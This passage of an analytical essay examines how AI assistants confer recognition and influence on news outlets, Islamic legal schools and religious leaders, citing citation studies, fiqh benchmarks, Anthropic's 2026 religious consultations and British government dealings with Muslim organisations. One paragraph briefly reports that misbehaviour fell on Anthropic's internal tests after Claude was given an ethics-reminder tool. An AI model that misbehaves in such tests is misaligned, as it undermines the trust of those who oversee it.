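For publishers, the resource link has two parts, payment from AI companies and money from readers who click through. Only some publishers are paid by AI companies. The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI, for instance, compensates it for short summaries and extracts that appear in ChatGPT with credit. Press Gazette reports that the deals have gone mostly to the largest English-language media companies, and that small, independent and non-English publishers have largely missed out. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal analysis,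 attributes this to scale, which gives large publishers bargaining power that small ones lack. In Canada, where the major publishers are suing, no news organisation had a comparable deal by March 2026.

If a licence also brought more citations, the same large outlets would gain twice, and their rivals would have little chance of catching up. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), by the AI visibility companies OtterlyAI and PressRanger, reports that pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence receive 48% more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. The study presents this as OpenAI rewarding its partners, but the same pages receive 46% more citations across all seven AI search platforms it covers. Although the seven include ChatGPT, which brings the two figures closer together, these publishers evidently have most of the same advantage on platforms run by companies that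 have no deal with them.

The likelier explanation for how often OpenAI's partners are cited is that they were already prominent when they signed. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that seven of the ten most-cited news sites in its study were OpenAI partners, but cautioned against inferring cause from the correlation. The Guardian had a larger share of the news links in Gemini than in ChatGPT, which its agreement with OpenAI can't explain. A better test would follow the same publishers before and after they signed, as Zhou and colleagues did with blocking.

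Publishers are earning less from clicks. IPPR says that people are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an AI Overview is present, and that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. Nielsen notes that AI tools send publishers far fewer visitors than older platforms do. A publisher could therefore gain visits from assistants and still lose visits overall. For example, if an outlet had 100,000 monthly visits from search and 1,000 from assistants, a 43% fall in search traffic would remove 43,000 visits, while doubling its assistant traffic would add only 1,000.

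The assistants' answers explain some of the loss. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four assistants about 140 recent articles from Canadian outlets. The share of answers that covered enough of an article's own reporting to reduce the reader's need to open it ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini. The rate was nearly as high for paywalled articles (64%) as for free ones (70%), usually because a free outlet had carried the same story. This is the break in the resource link described in the first section.

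A council might mind less than a newspaper when people read an AI assistant's answer instead of the source. A newspaper sells its articles, so an answer that replaces an article takes away a sale. A council mostly gives its rulings away and wants people to follow them, so an answer that spread a ruling would do it some good even if nobody clicked, provided the answer named the council.

### Being cited, visited and trusted

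AI assistants often don't name the news outlets they draw on. When Bridgman and Owen asked about the topic of an article without requesting sources, the assistants linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of their answers but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%. Gemini linked in 69% and named in 2%, while ChatGPT linked in 29% and named in 54%. The outlet that had published the article was named in only 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the assistant. Naming rose to 74–97% when the question asked for citations and mentioned the outlet, whose name the user therefore already knew.

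With web search off, the assistants showed at least some knowledge of 74% of the Canadian stories from before their training ended, and 92% of those answers gave no source of any kind. This silent use, which the first section treated as a marginal case of recognition, seems to be normal for news when an assistant answers from memory.

When the assistants didn't know the answer, they sometimes suggested where to look. Bridgman and Owen counted 6,845 such suggestions, and three large national outlets (CBC News, The Globe and Mail, and CTV News) received 63% of them. The Toronto Star, an important newsroom, received 2%. A suggestion to consult CBC News is a plainer endorsement than a link at the end of a paragraph, so these numbers may matter more than their origin in failed answers would suggest. They largely reflect one product's habits, however, because Claude made 71% of the suggestions.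 (Bridgman and Owen also used Claude throughout their own research, including to help code the answers, though they say that one or both of them checked the results.)

Users may not notice which news outlets an AI assistant cites, even when the names are in plain view. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which a user had chosen between two answers that both cited news. The choice had no detectable relationship with the political leaning or quality of the cited outlets, and users mainly preferred longer answers. But people can notice a name without basing their choice on it, and an effect too small to detect in 1,534 choices could still add up over millions of answers.

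In an experiment by Li and Aral, which Yang describes, adding citations to an answer made people trust the answer more, whether or not the citations were valid or relevant. The citations made the assistant more credible, whereas legitimacy conferral would require the assistant's mention to raise people's trust in the outlet. Both effects can happen together, as in the celebrity testimonial, but the first is not evidence of the second. If readers respond to citations without checking them, the cited outlet may gain very little.

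The BBC's absence from ChatGPT suggests a good way to test for the second effect. Researchers could give two random groups the same British news answers, with the BBC among the cited sources for only one group, and ask both groups some weeks later which outlets they trust and would turn to for important news. Opinions of the BBC would probably change little, since nearly everyone in Britain already has one. The experiment would be more informative with an outlet that few participants had heard of, which would also be closer to the Assembly's position.

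## Chatbots answering questions on which religious schools disagree

The three councils and their quarrel over cremation are invented, but Islamic law has many real disputes like it. A school of law, or madhhab, is a tradition of jurists who share a method for deriving rules from the Qur'an and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. The four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) accept one another as valid even where their rules conflict, and Shia Muslims have schools of their own. A fatwa is a scholar's answer to a particular question, typically based on one school's methods. No single body has final authority over all Muslims. State fatwa offices, such as Egypt's, compete with seminaries, independent scholars and websites, and a Muslim in Birmingham can ask several of them the same question in an afternoon.

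### One question and three ways to answer it

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025), a test of language models on Islamic law, uses the example of whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once held such a prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that this privilege belonged only to the Prophet, so the prayer is not prescribed for anyone else. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists reply that two authentic hadiths support the prayer, and that anyone who calls it a privilege has to prove it.

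Suppose a woman in Toronto asks a chatbot whether to perform the funeral prayer from afar for her father, who has died in Lahore, where most Muslims are Hanafi. If the chatbot tells her that the prayer is prescribed, it gives the Shafi'i and Hanbali position without naming either school. She may take the answer as what Islam teaches and learn only later, from an uncle, that her family's school disagrees. The two schools gain a worshipper who follows their rule without knowing it is theirs.

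The chatbot could instead list all four positions. Each school then gets one line regardless of its size, the same equal weighting that helped the smallest of the three councils. The list leaves out Shia schools and scholars who reject the idea of following a school, unless the designer adds them. It also doesn't change the standing of living authorities. A school isn't an organization that can collect donations or answer journalists' questions. The seminaries and websites that teach its rulings can, but the list doesn't mention them. If the woman still wants to know which position applies to her, she will probably ask an imam.

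A chatbot that asks a user which school she follows protects existing allegiances, since a Hanafi gets the Hanafi answer. Like the proportional rule in the three-council model, this leaves the present balance among schools as it is and slows any change in it. A convert or an emigrant's child may not know how to answer, and if the chatbot guessed from her parents' country, it would be assigning her to a school. The question also doesn't fit the many Shia Muslims who follow the rulings of a particular senior cleric.

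### Accuracy by school

Asking the user which school to follow is fair only if the model knows every school's rulings about equally well. To test this, Atif and colleagues built a benchmark called FiqhQA (fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence) from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the four Sunni schools' positions side by side. It has 120 questions, mostly about worship, in both English and Arabic, each with one reference answer per school. They told six models which school to follow. GPT-4o graded the replies, including its own, and human annotators rechecked a tenth of them. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models.

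| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 |

Many of the other answers were partly right, but GPT-4o was completely wrong in English on 23% of the Maliki questions and 10% of the Hanafi ones. A Maliki who named her school would therefore have received a false ruling more than twice as often as a Hanafi who did the same.

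Atif and colleagues describe the Hanafi lead as specific to GPT-4o, though their figures show one nearly as large for Gemini. They suspect the lead arises because the web has more Hanafi material, for example on the fatwa site IslamQA.org. The answer key is another possible cause. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the Hanafi reference answers may be more accurate than the rest.

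Other tests give some reason to doubt that the lead is general. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with multiple-choice questions in Arabic. GPT-4o scored lowest on Hanafi questions (76%) and highest on Hanbali ones (84%). *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, a slide presentation, reports that GPT-4o did better with prompts aligned to the Maliki school, the school on which it did worst in FiqhQA. The newer Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87% and 92% for all four schools in *IslamicMMLU*. The gaps between schools may well be closing, although choosing a ruling from four options is easier than stating one unprompted.

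In a smaller test, with 48 questions in each language, Atif and colleagues told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined about 90% of the questions in Arabic but only 20% in English, where it got 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined none in English. A user who gets no answer has to turn to a scholar or a fatwa site, so Gemini's refusals would have sent Arabic speakers back to the existing authorities far more often than English speakers. Many converts and emigrants' children ask in English, and chatbots seem most likely to influence these members.

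A model can also make a school more visible by attributing to it a ruling its jurists never gave. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions drawn from 38 legal texts of seven schools, three of them Shia. Some questions contained a false premise, as if the woman in Toronto had asked why the Maliki school requires a funeral prayer for the absent. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, and the worst accepted 86%.

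### The school a model chooses by default

If a user doesn't mention a school, the answer depends on the model's default. Abdelaal and colleagues measured this with 800 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four valid answers, one from each Sunni school. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't list the schools or ask which one the user followed. By this measure, a model without a preference would choose each school 25% of the time.

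The models did not all favour the same school. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi ruling 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues believe Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, and suggest that the Arabic models may have learned from sources there. This explanation is odd because Saudi Arabia and Qatar are traditionally Hanbali.

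The sizes of these preferences are doubtful. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after correcting for testing 26 models, with a chi-squared value of 16.06 (a larger value means the choices are further from an even split). But if GPT-5.1 chose one school on 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared value would be at least 48. Either far fewer than 800 of its answers counted, or one of the published figures is wrong.

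The 25% standard is one of several possible weighting rules. It treats the four schools as equals, so a model that chose each school in proportion to its actual following would count as biased. Even a model that met the standard perfectly would give only one answer to each question, so a user who took all her rulings from it would follow a mixture that none of the schools teaches.

### Whose texts a religious chatbot searches

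Some developers try to take the choice away from the model by telling it to answer only from a library they supply. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chatbot, also called Ansari, which had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. The chatbot searches the Qur'an, collections of hadith, an encyclopedia of Islamic law that runs to about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of commentary on the Qur'an. Its written instructions place it in the Sunni tradition and tell it to put consensus first, present the main positions fairly where scholars disagree, and avoid presenting a minority opinion as mainstream or declaring one legitimate position correct.

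This is close to plural weighting, and the developers publish the instructions for anyone to inspect. Yet Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school on Abdelaal and colleagues' test of defaults. The test's design may be part of the reason, because it rules out the balanced answers that Ansari is instructed to give. Kadous and colleagues accept the result as a sign that even a chatbot designed to respect every school has a measurable tilt, but don't identify the cause.

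A chatbot's choice of which texts to search could favor some schools over others without anyone intending it. In a sample of 22,081 conversations, Ansari searched the Qur'an in 52%, hadith in 44% and the legal encyclopedia in 34%. On the funeral question, a search of hadith would find the Prophet praying for the Najashi. The Hanafi and Maliki view that this was the Prophet's privilege is a jurist's argument, which a chatbot would be more likely to find in the legal encyclopedia. If it searched only hadith, it would probably give the Shafi'i and Hanbali answer.

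Ansari's answers also reach people who have never used it. Kadous and colleagues found that imams and teachers rely on it heavily to draft sermons and lessons. A congregation would credit such a sermon to the imam, which raises his standing, and the sources behind it may go unmentioned. The developers also offer Ansari as a tool that general assistants such as Claude can use. An assistant that did so would be deferring to a software project and making it an authority on Islamic law, although Kadous and colleagues insist that Ansari is no substitute for a scholar.

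A system built on a different library can cite different authorities. *FARSIQA* (2025) describes a Persian-language system that draws on question-and-answer sites including makarem.ir and al-khoei.us, which carry the rulings of individual Shia ayatollahs; hawzah.net, a seminary portal; and the Sunni site islamqa.com. Someone who asked Ansari and this system the same question could get two well-sourced answers that cite none of the same scholars.

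### Chatbots with a state behind them

Qatar's communications ministry sponsors the Arabic AI platform described in *Fanar* (2025). Its religious component, described in *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026), uses a classifier to sort each question into one of nine types, such as a request for a ruling, a verse or an inheritance calculation, and then passes it to a separate tool. People have used the system about 1.9 million times in less than a year.

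Fanar-Sadiq's tools differ in how they handle disagreement. When Sunni schools would divide an estate differently, the inheritance calculator shows the results side by side, for example the Hanafi division and the "majority" division. Here "majority" means a majority of jurists and their schools, regardless of how many Muslims follow each school.

Jurists disagree on how much wealth Muslims must have before they owe zakat, a yearly alms payment. They set the minimum at the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. Fanar-Sadiq's zakat calculator uses whichever is lower, following scholars who prefer this because more people then pay and the poor receive more. If gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1, someone with $2,000 in savings would owe $50 under the silver minimum of $595 and nothing under the gold minimum of $8,500.

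By default, Fanar-Sadiq's prayer timetable follows the Muslim World League, a body based in Mecca, which puts dawn at the moment when the sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. The Islamic Society of North America uses 15 degrees, so a fasting Muslim in Chicago whose mosque follows that standard would see dawn listed at least twelve minutes earlier on Fanar-Sadiq. Users who keep the default setting and rely on the timetable follow the League's standard every day, though few would think of this as taking sides.

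For rulings, Fanar-Sadiq searches classical legal texts, contemporary fatwas and scholarly articles. Abbas and colleagues don't name the fatwa sites, so an outsider can't tell which scholars the system favours. To check the inheritance calculator, they used fatwas from IslamWeb, which belongs to Qatar's ministry of religious affairs, as the standard of correctness. The calculator's results matched the fatwas in 91% of 883 cases, which they take as evidence that it is valid in practice. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports that IslamWeb has also built Fanar-Sadiq into its own service, where the system answers visitors' questions.

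A benchmark's answer key can favour one authority even if its designers don't intend it to. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic financial and religious reasoning, compares a model's fatwa with a single reference fatwa and gives up to four of its ten marks for reaching the same ruling with the same main justification. On a disputed question, a model that gave another school's valid answer could lose those marks. Training a model to score well would therefore train it to agree with whoever wrote the reference.

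Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain Chat. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, launched it in August 2025 and described it as fluent in "Islamic culture, values and heritage". Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model. According to Straight Arrow News' *Saudi Arabia releases most advanced AI chatbot with ‘Islamic values’*, safeguards are meant to keep it within Saudi Arabia's social and religious rules. If so, the state's preferred scholars have an obvious advantage over their rivals, but the number of experts doesn't show whose rulings the model follows on a disputed point. The FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU results don't show this either, because both benchmarks tested a much smaller model from the same family.

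### From fatwa websites to followers

Before chatbots, a Muslim with a question could type it into a search engine and read whichever fatwa came up. The sites that published the most answers now also attract AI developers, who need large collections of text. Elmahjub and colleagues describe chatbot training sets taken from IslamQA and IslamWeb, and a test of inheritance law based on IslamWeb's fatwas. They warn that relying on a single site could produce a "legal monoculture" that erases the differences between schools.

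The benchmark studies don't cover whether search visibility also won followers for the scholars behind these sites. Traffic figures alone wouldn't be enough to tell, since a reader may accept a scholar's ruling on fasting without noticing his name.

The usage figures for Ansari and Fanar-Sadiq have the same problem. They show demand for answers, but neither team reports which school or scholar its users followed before they started using the system or some months later. Whether using a chatbot changes whom people follow is therefore untested here, even for the most heavily used systems.

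Researchers could test whether a chatbot changes which authorities its users accept by asking new users whose ruling they would accept in a divorce, then asking them again after a year. Divorce would be a better subject than fasting because a woman who relies on a ruling that she is divorced needs her husband, both families and any future husband to accept the authority behind it.

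## AI developers consulting religious leaders in 2026

A company can recognise a religious authority before its chatbot answers anyone, by inviting that authority to help decide how the chatbot should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did so repeatedly in 2026. It wanted advice on Claude's constitution, the document setting out the values and behaviour it trains Claude to have, and on how good character forms and survives pressure.

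FāVS News mentions a small one-day meeting in January. On 30 and 31 March, Anthropic hosted about 15 Christians at its San Francisco headquarters. One of them was Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies. His account for the organisation, *Near the Room Where it Happens*, describes the guests as theologians, ethicists and philosophers. The Washington Post report that made the meeting public, reprinted by Beliefnet (2026), also lists church and business leaders. The group discussed what Claude should say to users who are grieving or at risk of self-harm and, according to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026), whether an AI system could be a "child of God".

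On 30 April, people from Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first roundtable of the Faith–AI Covenant in New York. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based body that works with clergy against extremism and trafficking, organised it with Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive. Shields wants the series to produce principles that AI companies will follow. In its statement on the meeting, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026) named these religious participants:

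| Community | Bodies named |
|---|---|
| Christian | Archdiocese of Newark, Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, World Council of Churches, United Church of Christ, Vanguard University |
| Buddhist | Won Buddhism of Manhattan, Buddhism and AI Initiative |
| Jewish | New York Board of Rabbis |
| Muslim | Masjid Muhammad |
| Hindu | Hindu Temple Society of North America |
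| Sikh | The Sikh Coalition |
| Baha'i | Baha'i International Community |

On 19 May, Anthropic announced in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Six days later, its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on AI. Olah admitted that commercial and geopolitical pressures influence every AI lab and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Anthropic, 2026).

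### Who received an invitation

Anthropic doesn't explain in its statement how it chose its guests, but some guests have described how they were invited. Cootsona got an email. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for names, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Such recommendations favour people the company's contacts already know. Several of the 15 guests in March belonged to AI and Faith. Anthropic says it will keep deepening the relationships it has formed, which gives early guests a better chance of returning.

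The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes Olah's first approach, in late summer 2025. He was looking for a "safe person" with whom to discuss whether AI systems might be conscious. He chose Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, and arranged an introduction through the philosopher Peter Singer.

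Choosing a theologian for his open mind on that question could favour one side of an argument among Catholics. The encyclical later declared that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* reports that Olah considered withdrawing from the Vatican event after reading an advance copy, then decided to support it despite disagreeing. A company that learned about Catholic thought mainly from sympathetic theologians would give their view more weight than their church does. But one early contact is weak evidence of how Anthropic picked the dozens of people who followed, and many of the 20 participants the New York Times interviewed had arrived sceptical about AI consciousness.

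The March guests seem to have come as individuals. Cootsona doesn't suggest that any church sent a delegate, and a university ethicist who explains Catholic teaching can't commit the Church to anything. The American bishops have official authority that Green and Camosy lack. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reports that the bishops set up their own AI task force in September and met technology leaders themselves. In New York, by contrast, the organiser listed institutions, so readers can ask who was missing.

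The list names no national Muslim organisation, such as the Islamic Society of North America, and its only Muslim entry is a mosque. It includes the United Church of Christ but omits the much more conservative Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, which had passed a resolution on AI in 2023, according to an Associated Press report in The Indian Express. The missing bodies may have declined to take part, or they may have sent someone who was not listed, since the statement mentions "other invited participants". The series has since reached other regions. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) describes an October meeting of African Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders in Nairobi, one of the cities on the Covenant's original itinerary.

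### What anonymity does

Anthropic didn't name the 15 groups it consulted. *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an October Associated Press report carried by ABC News, notes that the company's post doesn't list the traditions it consulted either. The number is also hard to interpret, because a "group" could be a world religion, a denomination or a local charity.

A developer confers less legitimacy on a religious group if it doesn't name the group it consulted. If Anthropic had consulted only the Council of Scholars and left it unnamed, the scholars might influence how Claude handles cremation without becoming better known.

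It also prevents the elders and the Assembly from objecting, because they don't know that Anthropic heard only the scholars. Outsiders have to piece together from interviews whether the company met Shia as well as Sunni Muslims, or Orthodox as well as Reform Jews. They can't even count the meetings with confidence. Scientific American describes one in late April with Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, which could be a separate Anthropic meeting or the New York roundtable, where the same communities had representatives.

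The guests were only partly anonymous, which may have affected who benefited. Those who attended in March agreed to the Chatham House Rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not identify one another. Many participants in the wider series also signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research. The March guests could still reveal their own attendance, so those who liked talking to journalists could become the public face of the consultation while others stayed unknown. A published list would have given every guest at least a mention.

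Other religious discussions of AI have also been private. Pho (2026) reported in *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* on 30 October that clergy had met in secret at the University of San Francisco to discuss AI.

### Serious exchange or publicity

Participants who have spoken publicly mostly thought Anthropic was acting in good faith. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, Green told the Washington Post that some guests had at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, but that he found its staff sincere and interested in learning. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended a meeting with Christians of several denominations, was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion. As the company's guests, they are not the most independent witnesses, though Green also said that some sessions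 were awkward and that people weren't sure what would happen to their advice.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called efforts like the New York roundtable a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that discussing how to make AI systems good assumes that companies should build them. Brian Boyd of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute saw some public relations in the roundtable, but also some earnest questioning. In The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that some technology leaders use religious language to attract attention and investment.

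Anthropic says that discussion in a session on neuroscience and character kept returning to mentors who act as an outside conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Misbehaviour fell markedly on several internal tests when the tool was built into Claude's decision process, though Anthropic hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from that of pausing to think. These are the company's own unpublished results, but they suggest that the meetings had some use besides publicity. They don't address Baker's question of whether to build the systems at all. In *AI能否把信仰变成道德模型*, a November column in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, 耿 argues that religious critics could press companies on such matters, including the pace of development and who holds power.

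Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to guess whether executives are sincere and prefers to judge their actions. Judging actions is also the better way to study legitimacy conferral. An invitation sent for publicity could raise a guest's profile more than a sincere one, because the company would want to advertise it.

### Religions as rule books

Other critics think the companies misunderstand what they are consulting. In The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral*, a longer copy of the October report, the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that people conventionally treat religion as a rule book. This approach suits religions built on scripture, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts those whose members don't see them primarily as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, adds that Buddhists and Hindus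 did not see their traditions as having clear boundaries before European scholars arrived.

If Keane is right, the format of these meetings already favours some authorities. A tradition with seminaries and professional ethicists can easily send someone to discuss moral principles in a boardroom. A tradition practised mainly through family ritual may have nobody who would claim to speak for it, and whoever accepts the invitation becomes its spokesman. Masuzawa's point also makes the count of 15 groups look less neutral, since somebody had to decide where one group ended and the next began.

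Anthropic's partial reply is that it wants to learn how good character forms, which is different from asking each religion for its rules. But character forms through worship, family and years of practice, and a visiting religious leader can do no more than describe these to engineers.

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, worries about homogenisation. He says living traditions absorb ideas from one another organically, whereas AI tends to mix everything together and make sense of none of it. This harm would be different from a shift in influence among the three councils. If a chatbot blended their teachings into one mild ruling, all three could lose influence to the chatbot even if none gained on the others.

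### Altman's weighted average

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed something like plural weighting for the whole world. In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The "or whatever" suggests he wasn't offering a precise rule, and Fortune (2025) reports that he thought it impossible to get the balance perfectly right. Anyone carrying out the idea would still have to decide what to weight and how to average it.

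Altman had earlier suggested using AI to poll billions of people about their values (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*). A poll would count individuals, including members who disagree with their leaders, so it would bypass the authorities and give them no recognition. A faith with 0.3% of the world's people would get 0.3% of the weight in a poll, but at the New York meeting one body was one of the 13 in the table, or about 8%. Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". Taken literally, this is closer to the three-council model's equal rule, which helped the smallest council.

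The averaging is harder still. Suppose a designer scores the three positions on cremation from 0 to 1, with 0 for the elders' ban, 0.5 for the scholars' exception and 1 for leaving it to the family. With followings of 50/30/20, the average is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35

A score of 0.35 might mean that cremation is usually forbidden but somewhat more acceptable than the elders think, a position that none of the councils teaches.

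The guests in March heard about a real case of this kind from another discussion. A Catholic had suggested that Claude could remind a despairing user that she is a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist thinker had replied that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could. A chatbot can describe both views to a student of religion, each at a suitable length, but doing so would not give a person in despair the reply they need.

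Altman told Carlson that philosophers and ethicists inform OpenAI's code of behaviour for its models, that he and the board have the last word, and that people should hold him accountable. This is more candid than claiming that the weight each community gets comes straight from humanity. Under this arrangement, a community that thinks its weight is wrong can blame him but has no vote in the decision.

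### What the guests gained

The best-documented gain is press attention. Several outlets quoted Green about the meetings, and his centre at Santa Clara, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, displays the coverage on its website, including a page for *The Pope is Warning About AI*. Green was already a leading scholar in the field, so some journalists might have called him anyway.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Consults Vedanta Monk Swami Sarvapriyananda On AI Ethics, Consciousness And Alignment* treated the consultation itself as news. It gave an Indian business audience the swami's account of Advaita, a school of Hindu philosophy that holds consciousness to be universal. The swami leads the Vedanta Society of New York. Other schools of Vedanta reject his account, but a reader new to the subject could easily mistake it for the Hindu view.

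Religious and local media also emphasised their own community's role. The Salt Lake Tribune, a Utah newspaper, ran the New York Times report as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), with a subheading that singled out a Latter-day Saint apostle. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic outlet, said Anthropic had turned to the Catholic Church because the company's directors recognised the Church's 2,000 years of experience in moral theology. Cootsona and other Protestants had been guests at the same summit. When rival churches are invited to the same event, each church's members can therefore hear mainly about their own church's part in it.

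The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, which organised the roundtables, may also have gained. Its New York statement named two AI developers. Two months later, its *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

There is much less evidence for the resource link. The guests got dinner at an expensive restaurant, a mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution, but there seem to be no published reports of later grants or donations. Nor has anyone reported that members of a religious community changed whom they follow. So far the case shows that the guests gained recognition and some visibility, but not that the balance among authorities has shifted.

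Some of the visibility has been unwelcome. After the New York Times report, the theologian David Decosimo accused Anthropic of courting religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". Letters from Leo, a newsletter by a Catholic commentator, went further and claimed that the company was asking its guests to set aside their own moral traditions. The Times interviews don't establish that anyone did, but scholars who accepted the invitation may lose standing if their fellow believers think they did.

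## The British government and rival Muslim organisations

British ministers have been choosing which Muslim organisations to meet since the 1990s. They granted recognition to one body, withdrew it, and offered it to that body's rivals. The case does not involve AI, but it has lasted long enough for researchers to trace the effects of both granting and withdrawing recognition, whereas AI developers have consulted religious leaders for only about a year.

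### A minister asks for one voice

When Muslims protested against Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* in 1988–89, they had no national organisation that British ministers took seriously. The UK Action Committee on Islamic Affairs, a group of middle-class activists in London, lobbied against the book with letters and petitions, without success. Mosque leaders in Bradford burned a copy in public. According to McLoughlin's *Muslim Organisations, Multiculturalism and the UK State*, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, told Muslim activists in 1994 to speak with one voice if they wanted more influence over the government. Within a couple of months the Action Committee had formed an interim body, which consulted more than 1,000 organisations and in November 1997 launched the Muslim Council of Britain (MCB). The MCB's affiliates are mosques, schools and charities.

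Representatives of more than 250 organisations came to the MCB's launch. *The Muslim Council of Britain* (2020), a history by the organisation's own leaders, describes its origins as grassroots and points to the surveys and meetings that preceded it. McLoughlin's account is compatible with theirs, but it suggests that even before any minister had recognised an organisation, the prospect of recognition gave groups that had failed to agree on a national body a practical reason to do so.

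### The years of access

Tony Blair's Labour government had taken office six months earlier and wanted a single partner for each faith. Braginskaia (2014) describes a close relationship between the government and the MCB in *Muslim Councils in Britain and Russia*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and documents. The MCB set up committees to match government departments, and its newsletter listed its official meetings under the heading "Whitehall encounters". The Foreign Office included MCB representatives in delegations to Muslim countries. The MCB's first leader, Iqbal Sacranie, received an OBE in 1999 and a knighthood in 2005, and The Observer ranked him the 246th most powerful person in Britain.

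This access brought some results. The MCB campaigned alongside Christian, Jewish and Sikh leaders for a question on religion in the 2001 census, and the government included one. The MCB also claims some credit for the 1998 decision to fund Muslim schools. By May 2004 it had 395 affiliates.

Recognition did not bring the MCB much money. McLoughlin describes a small, mostly volunteer support staff and notes that the first two leaders could afford the job only because they were prosperous businessmen. The MCB's leaders quote a 2004 study by Liat Radcliffe, who found that office-holders often paid business expenses out of their own pockets. Meanwhile, one government department after another wanted a Muslim organisation to consult. Even at the height of official favour, recognition seems to have brought the MCB work faster than income, a break in the resource link that the invented councils didn't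 face.

Ministers also expected support in return. The MCB backed military intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 within hours, but it opposed the war in Afghanistan that followed. McLoughlin writes that the government eventually began to publicly question the authority it had helped create.

### Ruth Kelly and the Sufi Muslim Council

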